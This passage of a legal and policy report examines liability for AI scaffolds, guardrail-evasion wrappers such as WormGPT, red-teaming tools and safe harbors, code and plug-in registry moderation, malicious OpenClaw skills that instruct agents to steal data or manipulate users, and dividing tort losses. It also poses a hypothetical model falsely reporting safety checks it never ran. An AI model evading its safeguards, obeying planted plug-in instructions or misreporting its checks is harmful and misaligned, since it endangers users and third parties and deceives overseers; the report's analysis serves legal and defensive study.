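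A filter meets one requirement that weaker measures fail, because it actually blocks requests. In a case against OpenAI, a judge found that a robots.txt file is only a notice asking automated visitors to stay away. A visitor can get in by "impertinently disregarding" it, in a passage that *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces. But a filter against threats doesn't protect a copyrighted work.

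The theory would work better for a filter that stops a model from reciting song lyrics. The lyrics have human authors, and a music publisher might require such a filter in its licence to the provider. A developer who sold a way around it could be liable under section 1201. The section may therefore apply to a tool like the one in Case D when it bypasses a lyrics filter, but not when it bypasses a guardrail against extortion.

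EU copyright law is unlikely to prohibit these scaffolds either. Its directive on computer programs bans supplying a circumvention tool only if circumvention is the tool's *sole* intended purpose. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice also held that the directive did not prohibit cheat software that changed the data a console game was using but not the game's code. The developer of a wrapper that changes what a model receives would have a similar defence.

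### Case D without stolen keys

If every customer in Case D had a paid account with the provider and the wrapper used the customer's own key, much of Microsoft's case would no longer apply. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be hard to make, because breaking a provider's rules is not by itself unauthorised access. That claim would become available again if the provider closed an account and the wrapper helped its owner regain access. A trespass claim would also be hard to make, because the provider has agreed to process the requests and been paid for them.

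The racketeering claim requires a pattern of particular crimes, and Microsoft alleges frauds committed with stolen keys. In Case D, nobody has misused another customer's account. A prosecutor might still argue that customers committed fraud by accepting terms they meant to break. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that obtaining money through a deal based on lies can be wire fraud even if the victim suffers no overall loss. It would be difficult to prove that customers planned the breach when they signed up and that the seller joined the plan.

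The trademark claim depends on what the wrapper produces. Azure automatically attaches data to each image identifying Microsoft's service as its source, and Microsoft complains that this ties its name to abusive pictures. A written threat normally has no such label. The claim is somewhat at odds with Microsoft's own interests, because Microsoft used this kind of data to trace the group and would presumably want other people to leave it in place.

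Of Microsoft's claims against the Azure defendants, interference with contract would apply best to Case D. Microsoft based that claim on the draining of its customers' accounts, whereas the provider in Case D could accuse the seller of persuading customers to break their promise not to bypass safeguards. The seller's advertisement is good evidence that the seller knew about the promise and wanted customers to break it. The provider could also sue the customers for breach of contract, and the seller too if the seller had an account. Microsoft didn't sue the Azure group for breach, since the group had used other people's accounts. The provider would have difficulty proving a loss, because it has been paid for every request.

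All these claims belong to the provider, whose losses are small compared with those of the people who received the threats. Section 1203 of the copyright code lets "any person injured" by a breach of section 1201 sue, but a court would probably limit that to injuries connected with protecting copyrighted material. The victims could sue the seller for aiding the extortion, but they would have to prove that the seller knew about it. An advertisement for evasion shows that the seller wanted customers whose requests the model had refused, but not that the seller knew about this extortionist. An advertisement that offered help with frightening people into paying would come much closer to showing that knowledge.

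Negligence is the more practical claim. The seller foresaw that the model would refuse some requests because they were dangerous, and deliberately removed that protection. Causation is harder to prove, because a person can write a threatening letter without AI. The victims would have a better case if the extortionist had used the wrapper to threaten hundreds of people in languages he doesn't speak, because evasion contributes most to harm when it gives the wrongdoer a skill or scale he would otherwise have lacked.

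### WormGPT and its successors

Products like the one in Case D are on sale. The original WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, appeared in 2023. It ran on an older downloadable model, and its developer shut it down that August. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two newer products that sellers had advertised under the same name on a criminal forum and that customers used through Telegram. Cato's researchers got the chatbots to reveal enough information to show that one ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

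Both sellers had wrapped an existing model in standing instructions to drop its usual limits, and neither appeared to have trained its own. When the researchers tested them, the chatbots wrote phishing emails and code for stealing passwords. Google's threat researchers found in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a product advertised as a purpose-built criminal AI, actually ran on several outside products, including Google's own Gemini.

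The sellers' choice of model affects who can stop them. If a wrapper calls Grok through xAI's servers, xAI can look for the pattern in the wrapper's traffic and close the account. Mistral released Mixtral's weights under a licence that doesn't restrict use, so a seller who runs a copy may not have broken any contract with Mistral. Section 1201 doesn't help with such a copy, because anyone may download and read it, much as anyone could read the software in a Lexmark printer.

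Criminal liability doesn't depend on these differences or on who owns the copyright in a filter. A seller in Britain who offers password-stealing help on a criminal forum plainly risks prosecution under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, whichever model the wrapper uses. In the United States, the place and wording of the advertisement would be strong evidence of intent, as they were against Taylor Huddleston, who sold his remote-control program to hackers.

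### Does evasion make a developer more to blame?

A developer who builds in evasion is usually more to blame than one who ships a careless default. The developer in Case C may never have thought about what would happen without a confirmation step, but anyone who builds a way around refusals must know that the provider considered some requests too dangerous to answer. The developer also makes evasion available to customers who lack the time or skill to build it themselves, so one decision affects everyone who buys the product.

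Some invented figures show how much the feature changes the mix of uses. Suppose customers send a model 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the others. It has then blocked 900 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, so the harmful share is

900 ÷ (900 + 990) ≈ 48%

Only 1 per cent of all requests are harmful, but nearly half of the requests that would succeed only with an evasion feature are. The developer of a general framework can truthfully say that almost everyone uses it lawfully, but the seller of an evasion feature can't say the same about that feature.

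The same figures also support the defence, because slightly more than half of the blocked requests are harmless. For example, a filter meant to stop poisoners may block a nurse who asks about fatal doses. If the filter blocked 5 per cent of harmless requests, only about 15 per cent of blocked requests would be harmful. Providers also refuse legal requests, such as those for erotic fiction, and a developer who gets around that restriction has done little wrong. So the developer's blame should depend on what the guardrail protects against and how well it works.

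Evading abuse monitoring is harder to excuse than evading refusals. The nurse needs an answer but doesn't need to hide the question from the provider. People with confidential work have a good reason to avoid monitoring, but on Azure they can apply to have it changed. The seller in Case D defeats both refusals and monitoring for anyone who pays.

### Safety testers

Testers have to try to defeat guardrails to find out whether they work. Microsoft publishes PyRIT, a free framework that automates attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses, and NVIDIA maintains a similar tool called garak. Under Microsoft's broad reading of section 1201, safety filters would count as access controls, and a court could find that both tools, including Microsoft's own, were primarily designed to circumvent them.

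Someone using a testing tool runs many attacks, counts the failures and reports them to somebody who can fix them, whereas the seller in Case D hands the forbidden text to a customer who wanted to use it. A framework's developer can make this difference clear by keeping records, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and writing documentation for people who have permission to test. These steps won't stop a criminal from using a copy, but they are evidence of the developer's purpose.

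The law gives testers limited protection. Section 1201 has an exception for security testing, but it applies only if the system's owner or operator authorises the testing. In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering studies of bias and other harmful output in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported them. The Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that the researchers' problems came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

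That reasoning fits the view that most ways of getting past a safety filter don't break a copyright lock, but it does little to help a researcher whose account a provider has closed. An exemption would not have protected the developers of testing tools anyway, because the *Copyright Law of the United States* allows such exemptions as a defence for people who circumvent a lock, but not for those who supply the means.

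Testers therefore depend mostly on providers' promises. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that providers should promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Researchers need both promises because losing access to the model would stop a study even if the provider never sued.

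In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. The company selling the office assistant in Case B could therefore invite researchers to attack its own permission checks, but they would need the model provider's permission to attack the model inside.

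## Code repositories and plug-in registries as gatekeepers

Microsoft distributes PyRIT, its tool for safety testers, through GitHub, a code-hosting site it owns. Anyone with a free account can also post a tool for evading guardrails there. GitHub's staff have to decide which projects may stay based on the code, its description and perhaps a few complaints, usually before any court has considered the matter.

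GitHub keeps each project in a *repository*, a folder of files with a record of every change. Other users can *fork* a repository, which makes a copy linked to the original. Package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, supply finished software that a programmer can install with one command. Plug-in registries supply plug-ins for agents in the same way. US law seldom makes these hosts liable for what users upload, and EU law does so mainly once a host knows about illegal content. The hosts' own rules therefore largely determine what stays up.

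### What a host can do

| Measure | Effect on someone who wants the code |
|---|---|
| Leave it up | None |
| Label it | Sees a warning but can still download it |
| Restrict it | Must log in, give contact details or ask for permission |
| Remove it | Must find another copy |
| Ban the author | Must find another copy, and gets no more updates from that account |

A label protects people who might harm themselves by accident, but not the people a user means to harm. In Case C, a notice that the framework ships with confirmation turned off might have led the small business to turn it on, but no label would have stopped the fraudster in Case A.

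Removing code also affects honest users, and removing it from a package registry can break other people's software. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over a name. Thousands of other projects depended on one of them, an eleven-line package called left-pad, and failed to build without it. npm restored left-pad and later made it harder for authors to withdraw packages.

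### The Microsoft Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released urgent fixes for flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already using to break into organisations around the world. Eight days later Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted code on GitHub that demonstrated an attack. GitHub took it down within hours, explaining that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

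GitHub's rules, as worded in November 2020, supported the removal because they banned any repository that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Read literally, they also banned many ordinary security tools that GitHub had left up for years. Critics pointed out that defenders use such code to check their own systems, and that a Microsoft subsidiary had suppressed research into a Microsoft product. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, replied that more than 50,000 servers still lacked the fix and that GitHub had also removed malicious code aimed at other companies' products.

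GitHub proposed new rules in late April. According to Cybers Guards, a security news site, many experts thought the first draft was harmful. GitHub published the final version on 4 June, and its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) credits public comments with improving both the rules and how the company explained them.

GitHub now expressly allows dual-use security code and assumes that people post it with good intentions. It bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malicious programs. Technical harms include downtime, physical damage and lost data. If dual-use code is very widely abused, GitHub may restrict access to a specific copy, usually by requiring people to log in, to disrupt an attack that is using GitHub to distribute it. Removal is a "last resort" (The Hacker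 News, 2021). Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the project's owner can appeal.

Jang would have a better case under these rules, because attacks on Exchange servers elsewhere would not alone justify a restriction. He might still lose if attackers were fetching his code from GitHub. He had posted it as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing snippets, and gists are an example in the current rule of content that GitHub may have to remove because it can't require a login to view them.

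### Tools for sexual deepfakes

GitHub's rule on deepfakes came from a different campaign. In an April 2024 letter, NCOSE (2024), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, called GitHub the world's hub for creating sexually exploitative technology. The group's researchers had found a 20 per cent increase in "nudification" repositories, which the group blamed on GitHub's "developer-first" approach to moderation and lax enforcement.

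Later that month, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) argued that sharing code always has some educational value, and proposed treating deepfake tools much as GitHub treats malware. The rule is stricter than the one on malware because it doesn't require an attack to be under way. GitHub bans any project meant for using AI media tools to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and any project that promotes or hints at such a use. To judge a project, its staff may look at the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and at the help its maintainers give. A court would look at much the same evidence to decide whether a developer had induced copyright infringement.

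The public comments on the proposal show how this works with a project that has other uses. Iperov, who developed the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab, objected that under the policy he would stop publishing his work and give it only to "VIP customers". GitHub replied that it hoped he would keep the project public with a few changes. It expected projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute sexual images made without consent. These changes concerned how he presented the program, and GitHub did not ask him to take down the face-swapping code.

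Neither rule clearly covers Case D. A wrapper that writes threats doesn't cause technical harm as GitHub defines it, and threats are not among the three kinds of banned material. GitHub would have to rely on its general ban on content that promotes unlawful activities, which the seller's advertising might breach. GitHub could act more easily against a wrapper like de3u, from the Azure case, if the documentation encouraged people to make sexual images of celebrities.

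### Two removals that GitHub reversed

GitHub also removes code under outside legal pressure. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade group, demanded that it remove youtube-dl, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. The association cited section 1201, the ban on tools for breaking digital locks, and pointed out that the program's test files named songs by artists including Taylor Swift. GitHub removed youtube-dl and several forks listed in the notice.

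The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented the maintainers, answered that youtube-dl handled YouTube's code the same way a web browser does and so did not bypass any digital lock. The maintainers removed the songs from the tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November, 24 days after the notice. GitHub also promised to have lawyers and engineers review every later section 1201 claim, to resolve ambiguous claims in the developer's favour, and to put $1 million into a legal defence fund. Hosts elsewhere may have less freedom. In 2023 a Hamburg court ordered the German company that hosted youtube-dl's website to take it offline.

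The second removal followed the US Treasury's sanctions against Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency mixer whose developer, Roman Storm, was later charged. On 8 August 2022, the day the sanctions took effect, GitHub took down the project's repositories and suspended contributors' accounts. The Treasury had listed cryptocurrency addresses and a website, but it wasn't clear whether the sanctions also prohibited publishing the source code. Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in teaching, posted copies on GitHub with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. On 13 September the Treasury stated that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code, and about a week later GitHub restored the repositories in read-only form.

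Both removals were cautious responses to unclear law. GitHub risked large penalties by keeping the code up and very little by taking it down. Each time, well-known outsiders supported the developers within weeks, but the lone author of an agent framework can't count on that support.

### Hugging Face, PyPI and npm

Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and small applications, some of them wrappers. Its content rules emphasize consent and consider how a model was made, how its developers handle it and how people use it. Authors can "gate" a model so that users must share contact details or wait for approval. In June 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board and deployed there. The code contained no malware, and Hugging Face was judging the model's output and Kilcher's use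 of it.

Package registries are much quicker to remove code than code repositories are, because people use registries to install code, often without reading it. GitHub, which also owns npm, considers npm a place for installing and running code, "and not for research", so it may remove an exploit from npm that it would allow on GitHub. npm usually replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder so that nobody can reuse the name. Since August 2024, PyPI's administrators have been able to quarantine a suspicious package, which prevents anyone from installing it while they investigate. By the end of that year they had quarantined about 140 packages and cleared only one.

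Hosts can reasonably consider whether people read code or run it, but agents make the difference less clear. A person can safely read a file of harmful instructions, while an agent that reads it may carry them out. A plug-in registry for agents is therefore closer to npm than to GitHub, even when its listings contain only text.

### OpenClaw's registry

ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, lists *skills*, plug-ins that consist mainly of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with code attached. In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 of them. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, reports 341 malicious plug-ins, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Many were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or video summarisers, with instructions to first install other software that stole users' passwords. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, confirmed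 every finding. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 plug-ins, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

Other audits found smaller proportions. *ClawdPwned* evaluated 2,556 plug-ins and judged 49 likely malicious. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, report the registry's own figures in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

| Audit | Plug-ins checked | Malicious | Share |
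|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

These figures don't prove that the registry became forty times safer between February and May. By May the maintainers had removed many of the early plug-ins, and the last row counts only the plug-ins that an automated review, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judged malicious. The same review marked another 25,504 as suspicious, often because they asked for broad powers or did not fully disclose what they did. Koc and colleagues chose not to estimate how common malicious plug-ins are.

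The maintainers changed the registry in two main stages. In February, they began sending every plug-in to VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus programs (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). OpenClaw said the registry would approve plug-ins judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones and rescan everything daily. OpenClaw also warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a plain-English instruction to do something harmful contains no virus.

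That warning proved correct. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious plug-ins that had got past the checks between February and May. Two stole data from Macs, and a third delivered similar malware in a file built to escape scanning. The fourth steered people who asked for financial advice to links that earned its author a commission. The fifth had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a token. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that the registry deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 alerted it. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described one of the five in March, but evidently nobody acted on that report, since users could still download the plug-in in mid-May.

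Since the second stage began in June, the registry has checked every new version of a plug-in before publication. An AI reviewer gives a verdict based on the results of three scanners, the plug-in's origin and its history with moderators. The registry also publishes a card stating who made the plug-in, what it can do and what the check found. OpenClaw had expected the scanners to agree on most plug-ins, but all three flagged the same plug-in in only 468 cases.

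### How good are the scanners?

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested the scanners against human judgement. Two people with security experience independently reviewed 180 plug-ins without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The best scanner, which uses a language model, caught 61 per cent of the plug-ins they thought needed a closer look. VirusTotal caught 25 per cent and the third scanner 22 per cent. The reviewers would have flagged about 24 per cent of the plug-ins that all three scanners had passed. "Needs a closer look" is a lower bar than "malicious". The percentages also may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from a pool of 276 older plug-ins whose files the researchers could verify.

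The language-model scanner also flagged about 19 per cent of the plug-ins that the reviewers considered fine. Suppose it were equally accurate at finding truly malicious plug-ins, and that 1 per cent of a registry's 65,000 plug-ins were malicious. It would catch

0.61 × 650 ≈ 397

and wrongly flag

0.187 × 64,350 ≈ 12,000.

A registry that deleted everything this scanner flagged would remove about thirty harmless plug-ins for each malicious one, and would still miss 253 malicious ones. With error rates like these, it makes sense that OpenClaw labels suspicious plug-ins and blocks only those with a malicious verdict, but this leaves users to interpret more than 25,000 warnings.

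Users don't do much of the checking themselves. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 per cent of listings had neither a star nor a comment, while 85 per cent of those they could read contained signs of sensitive powers such as running commands or using the network. The top 1 per cent of listings, about 650 plug-ins, received 21 per cent of downloads. A registry could have people review these by hand, but would need to repeat the review after updates. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who cloned plug-ins and added malicious code only later. One family of these plug-ins had 1.7 million downloads.

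### Does removal work?

Removing a malicious plug-in often leaves copies online. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with fake versions of popular plug-ins for coding agents. The account that first published them is gone, but on 26 November the security company AIR still counted 487 public GitHub repositories carrying the malware. Ahmed's *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (2026) reports the same figure. Of these repositories, 413 were forks and another 20 belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attacker had stolen. Banning every account that held the malware would therefore have punished a victim.

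GitHub keeps forks linked to the original repository, so it can trace them. In 2024 it removed 8,535 repositories at once after Nintendo complained about Yuzu, a program that runs Nintendo Switch games on other devices. The 413 forks may therefore reflect a failure to look for copies more than any technical limit. Copies uploaded afresh or to another site are harder to find. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that malicious PyPI packages stayed available on mirrors (duplicate servers) after they were discovered. Copying can also be fast. After the source code of a malware framework appeared on GitHub in May 2026, SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that copycat forks were running by the end of the same week.

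Deepfake tools have a longer record. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project. Many felt they had little power over misuse, because the licence let anyone use the software for any purpose and they thought the technology was coming anyway. GitHub's 2024 rule was meant to limit such projects in ways a licence could not. But in January 2025, *Wired* found more than a dozen repositories linked to deepfake pornography still on the site, including copies of code that GitHub had taken down.

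In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable AI models made to depict particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, mostly from the site Civitai. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The two counts used different methods, but they suggest that the ban made many of these models harder to find without eliminating them. GitHub's transparency reports count what the company removed and restored, but not how many people went on to use another copy, so they can't show how much removal reduces use.

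How well removal works probably depends on whether people are looking for the software. People don't look for a plug-in that steals their passwords, so removing its listing protects most of those who would have come across it. Someone who wants to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph will keep looking, although some people will give up if it takes long enough. Guardrail-evasion tools may be easier to suppress than either example suggests. Model providers keep changing their safeguards, so a copy that nobody updates may soon stop working, and banning the developer could do more good than deleting the files. This doesn't apply to tools built around a downloaded model, because the provider can't change the safeguards in a copy someone already has.

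### Should hosts judge what code is for?

A host that ignores purpose has to treat a tool for testing hospital networks the same way as a tool sold for extorting hospitals if their code is similar. Evidence of purpose is usually on the project's page, in the description, the links and the maintainers' replies to users. A host can act on that evidence in a day, and its mistakes do less harm than a court's because an author who loses a repository has not lost money or liberty. The host can also ask for a small change, as GitHub did with DeepFaceLab.

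OpenClaw's plug-in registry classified a browser plug-in as malicious because it openly advertised ways around websites' bot checks, although it posed no particular danger to the person installing it. Koc and colleagues compare this to security software flagging unwanted programs that aren't viruses. A registry that blocks a tool for evading websites' defences could block one for evading a model provider's guardrails on the same grounds.

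Judging purpose has serious drawbacks, however. An author can rewrite a description in minutes, so the rule catches people who are candid or careless and misses those who call their product a research tool. Security researchers have to describe attacks frankly to be useful, which makes their projects look worse than a criminal's bland listing. Developers who expect removal may move to private channels, as iperov threatened to, where nobody can study the code and build defences against it. Hosts also have their own interests. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells Exchange and is suing people over tools that evade its AI safeguards.

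Automated judgements can go wrong even with trusted authors. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers wrote a television remote-control plug-in that ClawHub's review marked as suspicious, because the plug-in could receive commands in ways its description did not fully disclose. The warning was fair, but it would have been a poor reason for a ban. Outsiders also need data to check whether a host's decisions are sound. During their study, Xiong and Zhang lost access to the registry's public archive of plug-in files and to the text of users' comments. OpenClaw has since published its scan results for all 67,453 plug-ins, which partly makes up for the lost access.

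Hosts have a strong case for removing code that attacks the person who installs it, and a plug-in registry should remove such code first and hear from its author afterwards. Hosts should require clear evidence, such as the developer's own advertising, before removing a tool because of what its users might do to others, and should try a warning or a request for changes first. They should label a tool with a careless default like the one in Case C.

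Authors can appeal GitHub's decisions, but GitHub's own staff decide the appeals. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaints process and cooperate with independent dispute-settlement bodies, whose decisions aren't binding. The Act exempts small businesses from these further duties, and the OpenClaw Foundation may well qualify. The foundation invites authors to email it if it has wrongly flagged their plug-ins.

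## How to divide the loss, and proposals to change the law

People harmed by a malicious plug-in usually have to sue to be compensated, even after the plug-in is removed. If several parties helped cause the harm, the court has to divide the loss among them. Which rule the court uses matters most when one party can't pay, and the scaffold's developer often can't.

### One injury, three defendants

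Suppose a warehouse company uses an agent to run its conveyor belts. The agent restarts a belt while a visiting lorry driver is freeing a trapped parcel, and his injuries cost him $900,000. The company never tested the agent on live machinery. A volunteer wrote the scaffold, which lets agents start equipment without human approval. The model provider knew that its model sometimes produced reports of safety checks it had not run, and didn't warn its customers.

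A jury finds three parties negligent and the driver blameless. Under *comparative fault*, it assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the warehouse company (the deployer), 30 per cent to the scaffold developer and 20 per cent to the model provider. The scaffold developer, a volunteer, has no money or insurance.

Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The driver collects $450,000 from the company and $180,000 from the provider, $630,000 in all, and bears the volunteer's $270,000 share himself.

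Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant owes the driver the whole loss. He can collect from whoever is able to pay, up to $900,000 in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call *contribution*. Since the volunteer can't contribute, the other two split the missing $270,000 in proportion to their own shares, 50 to 20:

- company: $450,000 + 5/7 × $270,000 ≈ $642,857
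- provider: $180,000 + 2/7 × $270,000 ≈ $257,143

| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | 50% | $450,000 | $642,857 |
| Scaffold developer | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Model provider | 20% | $180,000 | $257,143 |
| Driver's unpaid loss | 0% | $270,000 | $0 |

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a rich defendant with a small share of the fault. If the warehouse company also went bankrupt, the provider would pay the full $900,000, though it bore only 20 per cent of the fault. But under several liability the driver, who did nothing wrong, would not recover the other $720,000.

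A contractual indemnity can move the loss again. If the company had promised to indemnify the provider, it would end up paying all $900,000, though the driver could still collect from either. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that the largest AI companies use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model.

American states differ, and many mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant owes the whole loss only if its share of the fault is more than 50 per cent, so the driver would collect $630,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the provider to the company, he could collect everything. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering. If $300,000 of the driver's loss were for pain and suffering, he would collect the other $600,000 in full and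 70 per cent of the $300,000, or $810,000 in total.

The driver's own carelessness would also affect his award. If he were 10 per cent at fault, most states would reduce it by $90,000, but Virginia and a few others would give him nothing.

### Who should pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Two other common principles are that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the damage it does, and that the loss should go to whoever can insure against it or spread it over many customers through slightly higher prices.

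In Case B, where the office assistant sends a client's file to the wrong person, all three principles point to the same defendant, the company that sells the assistant. It could have made the assistant check recipients, it collects the subscription fees, and it can buy insurance.

The principles for dividing the loss conflict in Case C, where the free framework ships with confirmation switched off. The author could have prevented the loss with the least effort, by changing one setting, but earns nothing from the framework and probably has no insurance for it. The small business profits from the agent, and the model provider may earn money from every call. Either could insure more easily than the author, but the provider doesn't choose the framework's defaults.

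A legal system can use different principles for different purposes. It can hold the author to a duty of care, because the precaution takes so little effort, and use joint and several liability so that a victim's compensation doesn't depend on the author's savings. Joint and several liability has a drawback for free software, however, because a provider that might have to pay for strangers' mistakes has a reason to refuse service to frameworks it hasn't checked. That could improve default settings, but it could also shut out small projects that compete with the provider's own agents.

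### Liability without fault

Several proposals would let victims recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants courts to use the strict liability rule for *ultrahazardous* activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously dangerous however careful everyone is. His *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argues that advanced models pose a similar danger to computer systems because nobody can make their guardrails perfect. He suggests making the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable, which would spare judges from deciding what careful AI development looks like.

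Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally used the rule for risks of physical harm, which none of the four invented cases involves. The American Law Institute's current formulation also excludes activities in common use, and ordinary offices now run agents. The rule would also have an odd result in Case D. The model's host would owe compensation to the victims of the threats, while the seller who defeated the host's guardrails might owe them nothing under the rule. The host would then have to pursue the seller for contribution or breach of contract.

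Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more concerned with disasters. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His earlier work relies on strict liability and *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. In Noema he compared developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. He also pointed out that a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid a claim for a million deaths, so the threat of compensation gives it no reason to avoid an even larger disaster.

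His answer, set out in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, is to add punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where the harm is small enough to pay for but comes from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe. Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose one in every 10,000 such incidents becomes a $100 billion catastrophe, and the company could pay only $10 billion. The unpaid risk behind each incident is

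($100 billion − $10 billion) ÷ 10,000 = $9 million.

A court would add $9 million to the ordinary damages. If those damages were $1 million, the ratio would be nine to one, about as high as the US Supreme Court usually allows. But near misses often do little damage. If the incident had cost the victim $100,000, the ratio would be ninety to one, and a court would probably cut the award. Weil also concedes that the method fails for disasters that come without a warning incident.

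Neither Weil's proposal for punitive damages nor the Future of Life Institute's model bill would change anything in Cases A to D, because both concern model providers. The bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm on those who develop and release the most powerful systems. A $9 million penalty would also have little effect on a volunteer who can't pay $9,000.

Two drafts in Congress would reach further. According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. The database wipe in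 Case C was unintended, unlike the fraud in Case A and the extortion in Case D. Because the draft concerns developers' own models, it seems to place the liability in Case C on the model provider, which had nothing to do with the bad default.

### Better ways to judge fault

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for companies that develop general-purpose models, but would have courts extend it in two ways. They would recognise a duty to avoid financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They would also let a case go to the jury without further proof of carelessness if the model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. He suggests that developers should perhaps also owe a duty when a model makes or accepts a contract because of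 a malfunction, which might help someone in Sebastian Heyneman's position.

In a claim against a scaffold developer, it is hard to decide what malfunctioned. In Case C, the model misread an instruction and the scaffold acted on the misreading without asking for confirmation. A rule that allows carelessness to be inferred from the outcome gets the victim's case to a jury, but it doesn't help the jury divide the fault.

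More broadly, Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. A company that investigates may create evidence that a claimant later uses against it, and it would have less to disclose if it hadn't looked. He also warns that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take on more risky work in the hope of earning enough to survive. Legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate and disclose harm, or if they don't hire independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough and concludes that the most advanced AI also needs regulation before harm occurs.

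His argument is about model providers, and it applies to some scaffolds more than others. Outsiders can examine an open-source framework's code whether or not its author wants to know about its flaws. They can't examine the code of the hosted assistant in Case B, and its maker has the same reason as a model provider to avoid looking too closely. OpenClaw's developers are candid in their documentation, which claimants can use against them. A law that penalised silence would make such candour less of a disadvantage.

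Yao tackles the question of percentages directly. Under his test, a court takes the particular step that did the harm and checks the agent's log for four things:

1. whether a person had given the agent an overall goal;
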